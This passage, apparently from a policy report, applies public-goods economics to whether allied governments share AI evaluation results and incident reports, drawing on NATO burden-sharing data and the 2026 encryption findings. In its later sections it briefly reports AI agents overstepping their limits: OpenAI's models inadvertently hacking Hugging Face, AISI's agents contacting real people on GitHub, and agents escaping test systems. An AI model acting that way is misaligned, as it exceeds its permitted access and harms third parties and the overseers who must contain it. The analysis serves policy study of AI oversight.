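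A government may still withhold results, because sharing has small drawbacks that the example leaves out. Suppose the risk of a leak or the annoyance of a developer leaves the larger ally 0.1 worse off when it shares. If the smaller ally offers nothing in return, the larger one keeps its results to itself, even though sharing would be worth 4.08 to the smaller ally. If the smaller ally supplies three units and the larger one stays at five, the larger ally gains 2.43 and has good reason to share. The theory thus predicts that governments will share secrets mainly with allies that can offer something in return.

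Dependence also creates a risk of what economists call hold-up, in which one party comes to rely on another, which then demands more. The larger ally could demand more than three units of testing. The smaller one would accept any demand up to about 6.2 before preferring to test alone, although a demand that high would push total testing well above the optimum of eight. In practice, the larger ally might demand money or a concession on trade or foreign policy, which would add no testing. The smaller ally would then give up to about 4.1 for its partner's results, or up to about 5.4 if it had closed its own institute, since refusing would leave it with no test results at all. One reason to keep a modest testing programme at home is to guard against such demands.

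Governments can also share some information with the public and keep some for members of the club. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that a joint research project should publish safety insights for everyone but license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to member states, to give states a reason to join.

Free-riding can return inside a club. *Production of Collective Action in Alliance-Based Interorganizational Communication and Information Systems* examines information systems that companies share with their partners, and treats them as public goods because every partner can use them whether or not it has contributed. An AI incident database that opened fully to any government on the day it joined would have the same weakness.

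### Adding up, best shot and weakest link

So far, we have assumed that the allies' efforts add up. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that many collective goods work differently. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a vaccine and everyone uses the best one. With a *weakest-link* good, only the smallest counts. If each family on an island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the island floods when the water rises above the lowest stretch.

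Hirshleifer found that allies undersupply best-shot goods more severely, and weakest-link goods less severely, than goods whose contributions add up. Only the largest effort counts toward a best-shot good, so everyone else can stop contributing, whereas the smallest effort determines the supply of a weakest-link good, so a family that builds too low a wall gets flooded along with its neighbors. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play the three versions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly supported these predictions.

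The worked example gives different results under each rule:

| How efforts combine | Without agreement | Best for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| They add up: T = t1 + t2 | 5 in total, all from the larger ally | 8 in total |
| Best shot: T is the larger of t1 and t2 | 5, from the larger ally | 8, from one ally |
| Weakest link: T is the smaller of t1 and t2 | At most 2 each | 3.5 each |

Best-shot goods do no worse here than goods that add up, because the smaller ally was already contributing nothing. With a weakest-link good, the larger ally wants five units but gains nothing by contributing more than the smaller ally's two. It could do better by paying for part of the smaller ally's contribution. For example, both would gain if each went from two units to 3.5 and the larger ally paid 0.5 of the smaller ally's extra cost.

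#### Evaluations of models released worldwide

Testing a model that people use worldwide looks like a best-shot good. The model's weights are the same in Britain and Japan, so one thorough test of whether it can write attack code gives both governments most of the information they need. A second, weaker test of the same ability adds little.

If only the best test counts, the exclusion deal described above stops working, because the smaller ally's three units of testing add nothing to the larger ally's five. The smaller ally would have to improve its partner's test by contributing money, experts or questions the model has not seen. That may be a realistic way for a small country to earn access to results.

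The evidence so far fits a milder version, in which the best test matters most but others add something. The joint tests of o1 and of safeguards in several languages both found things that one institute alone could have missed. Economists call these "better-shot" goods, and *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) argues that well-chosen institutions can increase cooperation on them. For AI, that probably means one very thorough test plus a few checks designed to differ from it.

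#### Incident data

The value of pooled incident reports is much closer to the sum of each country's contribution, because each country sees mainly the incidents on its own territory. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 runs of an agent. A country that monitors 5,000 runs has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten such countries that pool their reports have a 99% chance and would expect about five cases, enough to suggest that the first was not a fluke.

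The first report of a new kind of failure is worth far more than the twentieth, and a large country with many users may see most kinds first. Pooling reports requires countries to record the same things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that shared evaluation and incident reporting may help with collective-action problems, but only if enough actors take part and the reports cover the activities that cause the hazard.

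A government that reports an incident bears the embarrassment itself, while everyone benefits from the lesson. That is the usual condition for free-riding, so the theory predicts that governments will report too few incidents, each hoping to learn from the others' failures.

#### Protecting shared secrets

Protecting a shared secret is a weakest-link good, because a thief can steal it from the ally with the worst security. The larger ally gains little from improving its own security while its partner keeps a copy on an ordinary office network.

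Varian shows that security tends to get worse as such a group grows if members differ in how much protection costs them, because each new member may be the weakest yet. In the model, adding identical members makes no difference, but this is too optimistic, since each additional copy of the data gives a thief another chance to steal it. Either way, allies have a reason to keep the group small, set minimum security standards, or help poorer members meet them.

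Uncertainty makes weakest-link goods harder to provide. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg find that when each participant knows only its own costs, even the best voluntary outcome for these goods is inefficient. An ally that cannot tell how well its partners will guard a secret may see little point in guarding it carefully itself.

### What a country gains from its own testing

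A country that tests models also trains experts, who can then advise its ministers and protect its own networks. Economists use the term *joint products* when the same effort produces both a benefit for the group and a private benefit for whoever makes it. Olson and Zeckhauser had noticed this in Portugal, which was raising troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola and may also have strengthened NATO. They drew the odd conclusion that some distrust among allies can be useful, because countries wary of each other build larger forces.

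Cornes and Sandler (1984) built a full model of this in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*. They preferred "easy riding" to "free-riding" because most countries contribute something, just less than they should. In their model, each unit of effort costs p and produces β units of private benefit and γ units of public benefit. The country stops where

p = β × (value of one more unit of private benefit) + γ × (value of one more unit of public benefit).

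When the private term is larger, the country keeps going for longer, even if its allies already supply plenty of the public benefit.

In the worked example, suppose each ally also gains ln(1 + its own effort) in expertise, and their efforts add up as before. Without an agreement, the larger ally now supplies about 5.4 units and the smaller about 0.7, for a total of 6.1. The smaller ally has started to contribute without being threatened. But extra testing is now worth more to both allies, so the best total also rises, to about 9.8. Private benefits therefore increase testing, but an agreement would still help.

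The private and public benefits can also strengthen each other. A government with good testers can do more with an ally's results because its staff understand the methods and can spot a bad comparison. Cornes and Sandler show that if this effect is strong enough, a country contributes more when its allies contribute more, instead of free-riding.

They used the idea to explain a change in NATO. While the alliance relied on American nuclear weapons, the smaller members could depend on deterrence that others provided. Under the doctrine of flexible response, which they date to 1973, NATO planned to meet an attack with conventional forces first. European members then needed armies of their own that worked alongside the nuclear forces. The model predicted that when their allies spent more, these members would cut their own spending by less than before, or even raise it. Cornes and Sandler report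 that a test on nine members strongly supported this.

For AI, the equivalent question is whether an ally can use a shared result without its own expertise. An ally needs little expertise to act on a warning to install a security update, but it needs specialists to use a technical report on how testers drew out a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. A country that wants to use such reports therefore has a reason to employ specialists.

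### Predictions that evidence can test

These models make predictions that the record of AI testing, intelligence sharing and incident reporting could contradict.

| Prediction | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest allies do more than their share of testing, and the others cut back in response. | Smaller allies spend less on testing, relative to their size, and reduce it when a larger ally does more. | Smaller allies expand their own testing as a larger ally expands. |
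| Governments share secrets mainly with allies that offer something in return. | Access follows contributions of tests, experts or intelligence. | Governments regularly give secret results to allies that contribute nothing. |
| Governments report too few incidents when reporting is voluntary. | Countries read others' reports but seldom file their own. | Voluntary reporting is common even when it embarrasses the reporter. |
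| Allies keep groups that share secrets small, or pay to improve their weakest member's security. | Groups set entry standards, and larger members help others meet them. | Groups expand without such measures and do not suffer more leaks. |
| Countries contribute more when they gain expertise from it. | Allies send staff to joint tests and build institutes even when they could rely on others' results. | Contributions stay low where the private gains are large. |

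A small country may spend little on testing because it is free-riding or because developers will not give it access to their models. Spending alone would not show which; one would also need to know whether the country had asked for access and whether it tested more once it got it.

### What the models leave out

The worked example assumes that each ally can see how much testing the other has done and believes the results. In reality, a government cannot judge a secret report before reading it, and its ally may have left out the most important part. Allies also deal with each other for decades, so a government that withholds a warning this year may not receive one next year. Bargaining theory and mechanism design, the study of rules that work even when participants have private information, would both help with these problems, and Gupta (2012), in *Designing institutions for global security*,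 argues that research on alliances should borrow more from them.

Each country in these models is also a single actor with stable preferences. Real governments contain agencies that disagree, and the agency blamed for a leak may not be the one that benefits from an ally's thanks. Elections can also change what a government wants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that new leaders often put competitiveness ahead of cooperation and abandon agreements their predecessors negotiated. An ally that had cut its own testing because it relied on one of those agreements would then be short of both test results and testing staff.

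The example is too simple for AI because it assumes that more shared information is always welcome. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that software built for safety research could also speed up the development of more capable models, or help a rival. This concern is weaker among allies, but their companies also compete with one another.

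The example's largest omission is probably the developers. The two allies can buy as much testing as they like at a cost of 1 per unit, but AISI cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. A developer that expects its results to be shared may allow less testing. Suppose that sharing with the smaller ally led the developer to cut the larger ally's testing from five units to three. The larger ally's payoff would fall from 5.75 to 5.32, so it would prefer to keep its results secret. The smaller ally's payoff would rise from 1.30 to 4.16. Sharing would still be much better for the two countries together, but the larger ally would have no reason to share unless the smaller one made up its loss.

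## Do allies free-ride on each other's testing and reporting?

NATO members free-ride on each other's defence spending, though only a little and over many years. Governments do not yet appear to free-ride on each other's AI testing, and some small states do more testing than their size would suggest. In theory, free-riding is more likely with incident reports, but hardly anyone has measured whether it happens.

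### Sixty years of NATO data

The correlation of 0.49 that Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO's 1964 figures was probably not due to chance. One that strong would arise by chance less than one time in twenty, and the result held when they allowed for income per head. But 14 countries is a small sample. Leaving out Luxembourg lowers the correlation to 0.36, which could plausibly be chance, while leaving out Portugal instead raises it to 0.73.

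Large countries may spend more on defence whether or not they have allies, so even a firm correlation between size and spending would not prove free-riding. Oneal and Whatley pointed out in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88* (1996) that researchers had rarely checked how the two were related among states outside alliances.

The pattern also faded soon after Olson and Zeckhauser published. In *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, Sandler and Shimizu review later tests, which found almost no significant correlation for the years 1967 to 1999. The correlations they calculate for 1999 to 2010 range from −0.02 to 0.27, and none is significant.

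The usual explanation is NATO's move to flexible response. Conventional forces sent to protect one ally are unavailable to protect another, as Runje and Kotarski (2026) write in *Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future*. Members that wanted protection on their own borders therefore had to pay for more of it themselves. Sandler and Shimizu give 1967 as the official date of the move, while Cornes and Sandler date it to 1973.

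NATO's history suggests that allies are more likely to free-ride on AI test results that are published than on those kept secret. A published result is a public good, as the nuclear deterrent was in the early 1960s, when the evidence of free-riding in NATO was strongest. An ally cannot count on seeing a secret result, so it has more reason to test for itself.

Sandler and Shimizu also compared what each member paid with what it gained. They estimated gains by averaging a country's shares of NATO's income, population, exposed borders and terrorist attacks. Earlier researchers using similar measures had found that payments and gains roughly matched through the 1990s, but Sandler and Shimizu found that they stopped matching after 2002, as NATO expanded and fought in Afghanistan. America's share of the alliance's military spending rose from 55.5% in 1999 to 70.4% in 2010, with no clear rise in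 its share of the gains. The measure is crude, since it gives Canada about 17% of NATO's benefits, largely because of its very long coastline. Sandler and Shimizu also caution that some American spending serves interests outside NATO.

A more direct test is to see whether members cut their own spending when their allies spend more. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, tested this for 27 members using data up to 2021. They gave more weight to allies whose capitals were closer together and accounted for the fact that budgets tend to stay near the previous year's level. They estimated that if all the other allies permanently raised their spending by 1%, a typical member would cut its own by 0.21% to 0.31% over 15 years, but by only about 0.016% immediately. The result held when they excluded the United States and when they accounted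 for Russian military spending.

This is probably the best evidence that NATO members free-ride, but the effect is modest and may not occur in all alliances. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with small economies free-ride. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, found the most free-riding on equipment and less on personnel. If AI testing followed the same pattern, allies would employ some testers but leave the expensive computing to others.

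Danger can keep allies from free-riding to save money. *Contributing to the global public good* (Krüger and Neugart, 2026) uses Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea as a natural experiment, comparing NATO members with artificial "control" countries built by combining data from other states. Members that bordered Russia or Ukraine raised their military spending by more than their controls did. The other members could have relied on this extra spending and cut their own budgets, but they did not.

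By 2026 the pattern of 1964 had largely reversed. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports NATO's estimates that Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland will spend between 4.7% and 5.3% of national income on defence that year, while the United States will spend a little over 3%. The European allies and Canada now account for 42.7% of NATO's spending, up from 30.3% in 2021. They are responding to the Russian threat, American pressure and a target they all agreed in 2025, so NATO's experience cannot show how much each of these would have raised spending alone.

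Low spending can also be part of a bargain. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, argues that if European allies appear to free-ride, it is because they agreed during the Cold War not to acquire their own nuclear weapons. In return for protecting them, the United States got something it wanted that does not appear in defence budgets.

### Who contributes to AI testing

NATO publishes its members' defence spending every year, using a common definition. The Network has no equivalent for AI testing, and national accounts are a poor substitute. For example, the 2026–27 spending plans of Britain's science department (DSIT, 2026) group AI with broadband, telecoms and media regulation. The combined heading covers £147.8 million of day-to-day spending and £451.1 million of capital spending, and the tables do not show AISI's share.

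Staff and output give a rough idea of Britain's effort. According to DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026), AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that figure counts evaluations rather than models, so the two are not strictly comparable. Britain's economy is only about an eighth the size of America's, so unless AISI's tests were much shallower, Britain has done more than its share, whereas the theory predicts that the smaller ally will do less.

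The Network's joint exercises are the other place to look. Singapore helped lead all three, although its economy is about a fiftieth the size of America's, while the United States is listed only for the first. UK AISI sets out who did what in the third:

| Member | Tests of fraud and data leaks | Tests of hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the work | |
| United Kingdom | | Led the work and ran tests |
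| Australia | Checked Singapore's grading, translated tasks, graded answers | Ran tests, analysed transcripts |
| European Union | | Ran tests, analysed transcripts |
| France | Wrote new tasks, translated tasks, graded answers, varied the test settings | |
| South Korea | Checked Singapore's grading, translated tasks, graded answers, varied the test settings | Analysed transcripts |
| Kenya | Wrote new tasks, translated tasks, graded answers | Analysed transcripts |
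| Canada | Translated tasks, graded answers | Analysed transcripts |
| Japan | Checked Singapore's grading, translated tasks, graded answers | |
| United States | Not listed | Not listed |

(A blank means that UK AISI lists no contribution to that part.)

Kenya has by far the smallest economy in the Network, yet it wrote new tasks and analysed transcripts. The United States, which has the largest, is the only member missing from the list of participants. This suggests that small members do not simply wait for the largest to do the work.

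However, the table has serious limits as a test of free-riding. It shows which jobs each member took on but not how much time or money the member spent on them, and translating a set of tasks takes much less of both than testing a new frontier model. The United States also ran dozens of evaluations outside the Network. It may have decided that its testers' time was better spent elsewhere, and other members may still have benefited from the results it published.

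Specialisation or a lack of access to unreleased models could produce the same lopsided figures as free-riding. If one thorough test is enough to measure a model's hacking ability, it makes sense for Britain to pay for that test while Japan pays for tests in Japanese. Japan's budget might then be much smaller, even though both countries had agreed to the arrangement and gained from it.

Researchers also can't yet run the kind of test that Kuokštytė and Kuokštis ran on NATO, because they would have to follow each institute's budget for years to see whether it shrank when AISI or CAISI expanded. AISI, the oldest of these institutes, dates only from November 2023. In NATO the effect was barely visible in the first year, so an effect of the same size among AI institutes could exist today and be undetectable.

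### Why a small state might pay for testers anyway

The best argument against the worry about free-riding is that a government needs its own testers to make use of anyone else's tests. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made a similar point about corporate research around 1990. They argued that besides producing inventions, a firm's research gives it the ability to recognise, understand and apply what others have discovered, which they called *absorptive capacity*. A firm that closes its laboratory to rely on its rivals' discoveries may become unable to understand them.

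AI test results are hard to interpret without that kind of knowledge. Suppose Canberra receives a secret report that an agent failed 70% of a set of hacking tasks. An official with no testing experience might find this reassuring. Someone who had worked on the third exercise would ask whether the test machines were faulty, how many attempts the agent got, and whether it stopped before reaching its text limit.

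Testing can also bring commercial benefits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an industry of firms and research groups that has grown up around AISI and checks AI systems for others. The British government estimates that this industry accounts for 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also argue that if Inspect, AISI's testing software, became the industry standard, British firms would have an advantage because they could hire people already trained on it. AISI may not have caused most of the industry's growth, but the prospect of more growth gives Britain a reason to fund testing even when other countries use the results for free.

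Being able to understand and use an ally's findings is a reason to employ some testers, but a government may need far fewer people to read a report than to produce one. A dozen specialists might be enough to question CAISI's methods and advise ministers on its findings. If every smaller ally hired only that many, each could use the results, but the alliance would still depend on one or two countries to produce them.

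That would be a loss, because a second test is useful even when it finds nothing new. Suppose a thorough test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If a second institute runs an equally good test and its errors are unrelated to the first's, the chance that both miss it is 4%. A check of this kind revealed the error in Singapore's mathematics score.

The second test is a much weaker check if both institutes make the same mistakes. If half of the 20% chance of a miss comes from a flaw in software they both use, the chance that both miss the capability is about 11%. The spread of Inspect among national institutes makes their results easier to compare but increases the risk of a shared error. A second test is therefore most useful when a different team designs it with different tools, which usually costs more than rerunning the first team's test.

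Checking another institute's results has its own free-riding problem, because the institute that runs the check pays for it while everyone who relies on the original result benefits. Absorptive capacity solves only part of this problem, since testers probably learn less from repeating another country's work than from a new project. Still, Australia, Japan and South Korea all checked Singapore's grading in the third exercise, so allies will do at least some of this work when somebody organises it and divides it up. It is much less certain that they would pay for an independent second test of an unreleased model.

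### Free-riding on reports

Free-riding on reports needs a separate explanation, because a government that has already investigated an incident saves almost nothing by not sending the report to its allies.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, show why even partners with nothing to hide might withhold what they know. In their model, two firms each want to protect a set of data. A firm loses L if someone breaks in, and the probability P of a break-in falls as the firm spends more on security. The firm chooses its spending, x, to make the total expected cost as small as possible:

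P × L + x

Sharing lets each firm use a fraction θ of what the other's spending has taught it. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm exactly as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 if it were alone. With sharing, each spends 10 minus whatever it gets from its partner:

x₁ = 10 − θ₂x₂ and x₂ = 10 − θ₁x₁

If both share half of what they know, each spends 6.67 and gets the equivalent of another 3.33 from its partner. Both are as secure as before and each has saved a third of its budget. They have responded sensibly to cheaper information, and so far nobody has a reason to complain. But look at what happens when firm 1 stops sharing and firm 2 continues:

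| Who shares half of what they know | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Only firm 2 | 5 | 10 |

Firm 2 now gets nothing from its partner, so it goes back to spending 10. That gives firm 1 more to learn from, and its own spending falls from 6.67 to 5. A firm that shares generously therefore encourages its partner to spend less, and then has less to learn from that partner.

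Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to themselves will share nothing. In this example, firm 2 would spend 10 whether or not it stopped too. Since it no longer gains anything from sharing, even a small cost, such as a lawyer's time, would be enough to make it stop.

In the model, sharing can also make a firm less secure. In one example, a firm that receives shared information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the probability of a break-in rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose, but outsiders who depend on its security may be worse off. Similarly, a government that receives its allies' warnings about AI might cut back its own search for incidents and so have fewer to report to others.

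A government's incentive to withhold test results depends on its partner doing less when it receives more. Absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge, could reverse that response. Gordon and colleagues mention that shared information could make a firm's own spending more useful and so lead it to spend more, but they call this unrealistic for computer security. It is more plausible when an ally needs skilled testers to use a complicated evaluation. A simple incident report may need little skill to use, so there is less reason to expect the same effect.

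The model leaves out two reasons to keep quiet: a firm may gain when a rival suffers a break-in, and admitting to its own is embarrassing. Firms in the model also decide only once how much to share, whereas governments can withhold information from an ally that withholds it from them, which makes sharing easier to sustain than the model implies.

Evidence from practice is scarce. In the late 1990s the US government began encouraging companies to form information sharing and analysis centres, in which firms from the same industry warn each other about attacks. Joining and reporting were both voluntary. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of companies said they told no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said they told one of these centres.

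These figures are consistent with free-riding but do not establish it. Some of the companies may not have belonged to a centre, and the survey did not show whether the silent ones were using other companies' reports. Gordon and colleagues described the available evidence as largely anecdotal and called for more rigorous studies. The survey is 24 years old, and companies' habits may have changed since.

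The public record of AI incidents is too sparse even for a comparison like this. AISI's report on its own agents shows that a government body will sometimes publish an embarrassing failure. A proper test for free-riding would count how many reports each country files and how many it reads, and allow for how widely its people use AI. For now, the evidence supports only the conclusion that many organisations stay silent when reporting is voluntary. They may be relying on others to report, or they may fear the consequences of reporting.

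## Why do governments keep this information from their allies?

Governments keep test results and incident reports from their allies mainly because they worry that an ally might leak the information, use it for its own spying or pass it to a regulator, and that the developer that supplied it might stop cooperating. Governments also benefit from knowing something first, and they may be embarrassed by sharing reports of their own mistakes. The concern about developers is probably the hardest to address while testing is voluntary.

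### More readers, more leaks

Every government that receives a secret can lose it to a spy, a hacker or a careless official. Suppose that each of n members leaks a particular secret with probability p, and that one member's leak has no bearing on another's. Each member keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

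1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody knows how likely each member is to leak shared information. If each independently had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be 9.6% with five members and 18.3% with ten.

The same reasoning gives a rule for admitting one more member. The newcomer makes a difference only if the existing n members would all have kept the secret and the newcomer then leaks it, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^n. If a leak would cost the existing members L, and the newcomer brings them benefits worth b, they should admit it when

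b > p(1 − p)^n × L

With p at 2% and L at 100, a sixth member must bring benefits worth at least 1.8 and an eleventh at least 1.6. The required benefit falls slightly because a secret held by ten governments is more likely to have leaked already. Groups may still want to stay small, since a new member usually adds less once the group has the tests and experts it needs. A careless applicant must also bring much larger benefits. One with a 10% chance of leaking would add 9.0 percentage points to the risk for a group of five, almost as much as the first five members together.

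The rule lets the country that holds the information decide whether to share it, without accounting for how much the new recipient would benefit. Britain could therefore withhold a warning from Japan even if the warning would help Japan far more than the extra risk of sharing it would harm Britain.

The assumption that leaks are independent is doubtful, so the estimated risk could be too high or too low. Allies often use the same software and secure networks. If one flaw in a shared network caused every leak, all the members would leak together, and the chance of a leak would stay at 2% however many had joined. But officials may take less care when a leak would be hard to trace to them. If each member's chance of leaking rose from 2% to 3% as the group grew from five members to ten, the chance of at least one leak would be 26.3% instead of 18.3%.

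A leaked test result can do harm even if it contains no instructions. Thurnherr points out that it can steer a hostile state or a criminal towards a line of research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

Still, allies may account for only a small part of the risk. The developer's staff and several agencies at home usually know the secret already. If together they had a 20% chance of losing it, telling one ally with a 2% chance would add just 1.6 percentage points. For example, AI companies were making progress in 2026 on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that American intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and notes that the companies are in charge of their own security. Keeping the findings from Canada would not have protected them from being stolen from the companies.

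### Findings that attackers can use

Some findings are *dual-use*, meaning that they help attackers as well as defenders. If a test shows how a model can get into a hospital's network, the hospital can use the result to fix the weakness, but a criminal could use it to break in. The government that holds the result may also be tempted to exploit the weakness.

The clearest recent case is the encryption findings of 2026, which stayed secret for months. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it relies on mathematical problems too hard for computers to solve in a reasonable time. According to VandeHei, whose account names no officials, at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help defeat it. They had not broken encryption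 but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether they all did.

According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office told the public on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

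Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

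The companies did not mention telling any other government. Britain agreed with the NSA's assessment on 3 December, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), but the prime minister's office did not say when it had learned of the findings. The NSA could have briefed its Five Eyes partners in the summer, or British ministers could have found out the day before. European Union officials seem to have known less. Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico, describes them trying to assess the danger and calm the public with little reliable information. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europe to get the most important information late.

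The US government had a good reason to protect the details. A software company can often fix an ordinary flaw with an update, but a weakness in the mathematics requires organisations to replace the encryption itself. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish doing so. Meanwhile, the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. An attacker who learned the methods could therefore exploit them for years.

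Allies have some reason to suspect that the NSA had a less defensible motive. It breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might want to keep a weakness for its own use. No public evidence shows that it did so here, and it reduced the value of any such weakness by urging organisations to replace vulnerable encryption. But an ally that learned in December what the NSA had known since the summer may wonder what the agency did in the meantime.

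A government can often share the warning without the method. A bank in Brussels needs to know which encryption to replace and how quickly, but not how anyone would break it. The December announcements were an attempt at this, though not a very successful one. The NSA listed encryption methods that its contractors should remove, all already unapproved for national security systems, but it did not say whether anyone had weakened them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was. A confidential briefing on the severity of the weaknesses could have helped an ally, even without the mathematics.

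Governments have shared safety information even with enemies while keeping sensitive details secret. In the early 1960s, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

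Secrecy may also delay similar discoveries for less time than officials hope. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, so a third laboratory could probably make them too. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In a July comment that Willison (2026) quoted, another cryptographer, Matthew Green, welcomed AI's new ability to find such weaknesses. He thought there could be no better time for it, because the world is still choosing new encryption and can drop schemes that fail.

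That argument is strongest for systems that few people use yet. In the same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and in a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected any system in use, so publishing them helped researchers everywhere and gave attackers nothing to exploit. The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government, however, concern encryption that people rely on now.

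### What developers fear

Developers can stop showing AISI their unreleased models if it shares the results too widely. They gain little from wider sharing, and each new reader makes it more likely that a competitor, a journalist or a regulator will see the results.

Developers have the most reason to worry about test results reaching a regulator. AISI does research and cannot fine anyone, but the European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act and can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. If sharing a test result created even a 1% chance of that fine, the expected cost would be €12 million, which may well be more than the test is worth to the developer.

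The Network's membership makes this more awkward. The EU's AI Office, which took part in the Network's third joint exercise, is part of the Commission, so a result that AISI sent to every member would reach the institution that can fine the developer.

An institute that loses a developer's trust can lose more than access to one model. Thurnherr notes that an institute without legal powers might not know what information to ask for, and that working with the company on standards would also become harder. Governments can also discourage developers from sharing models for their own reasons, as the White House did when it asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI.

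Investors add to the pressure to keep results secret. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A bad result that leaked before a stock-market listing could cost a company far more than most fines.

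Withholding results from the Commission protects developers less than it seems to, because the AI Act lets the Commission ask them for information and evaluate their models itself. A company that sells in Europe cannot avoid that scrutiny by sharing results only with the British government. Developers could also gain from wider sharing. Thurnherr argues that if institutes aligned their methods, companies would face fewer conflicting demands, and a developer might let more governments see its results if one test satisfied several of them.

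Governments could promise to use shared results only for research, much as regulators in other industries sign confidentiality agreements. A developer might doubt such a promise from the Commission, because an official who reads that a model breaks the law could ask the developer for the same evidence through formal channels.

### Head starts and embarrassment

A government that learns of a danger first can protect its own companies first. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they originally expected. They could start planning as soon as they made their discoveries, while most foreign banks and telephone companies could not start until December. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to America's "commercial leadership"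 as well as its national security.

Governments also have reason to share this information with few people because anyone who learns it early could trade on it. Caputo and colleagues report that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared as investors tried to make sense of the warnings.

For encryption, though, a head start over allies is worth less than it looks, because both the sender and the receiver of a message need to support the new method. An American bank that upgrades early cannot fully protect its messages to a German bank until the German bank upgrades too. The United States therefore gains from warning its allies promptly, even if it puts no value on their safety.

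Embarrassment is a stronger motive for withholding incident reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI admitted in August it could have reacted sooner. If a government institute admitted a similar failing to its allies, they would probably question its competence and perhaps share fewer secrets with it. Its ministers might also face hostile questions at home if the report leaked.

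The political scientists Carnegie and Carson make a more respectable case for keeping violations quiet in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. They argue that publicity can undermine international rules by revealing that more states are breaking them than people had thought, and by making the violations look more threatening to other states. Governments that understand this publicise violations selectively. Similarly, some developers might come to treat escapes as normal if they learned that agents escaped from test systems every week. But Carnegie and Carson studied nuclear proliferation, and their argument is about publicity, so it gives a government little reason to hide an incident from a few allies who would keep it confidential.

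Hiding an incident can also fail. AISI's agents approached real people on GitHub, so outsiders knew about the incident before AISI published its report. If one of them had made it public first, AISI would have had to explain its silence as well as the mistake. Governments can more easily hide incidents that stay inside a laboratory, and those may be the ones their allies most need to know about.

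### Can an ally trust what it receives?

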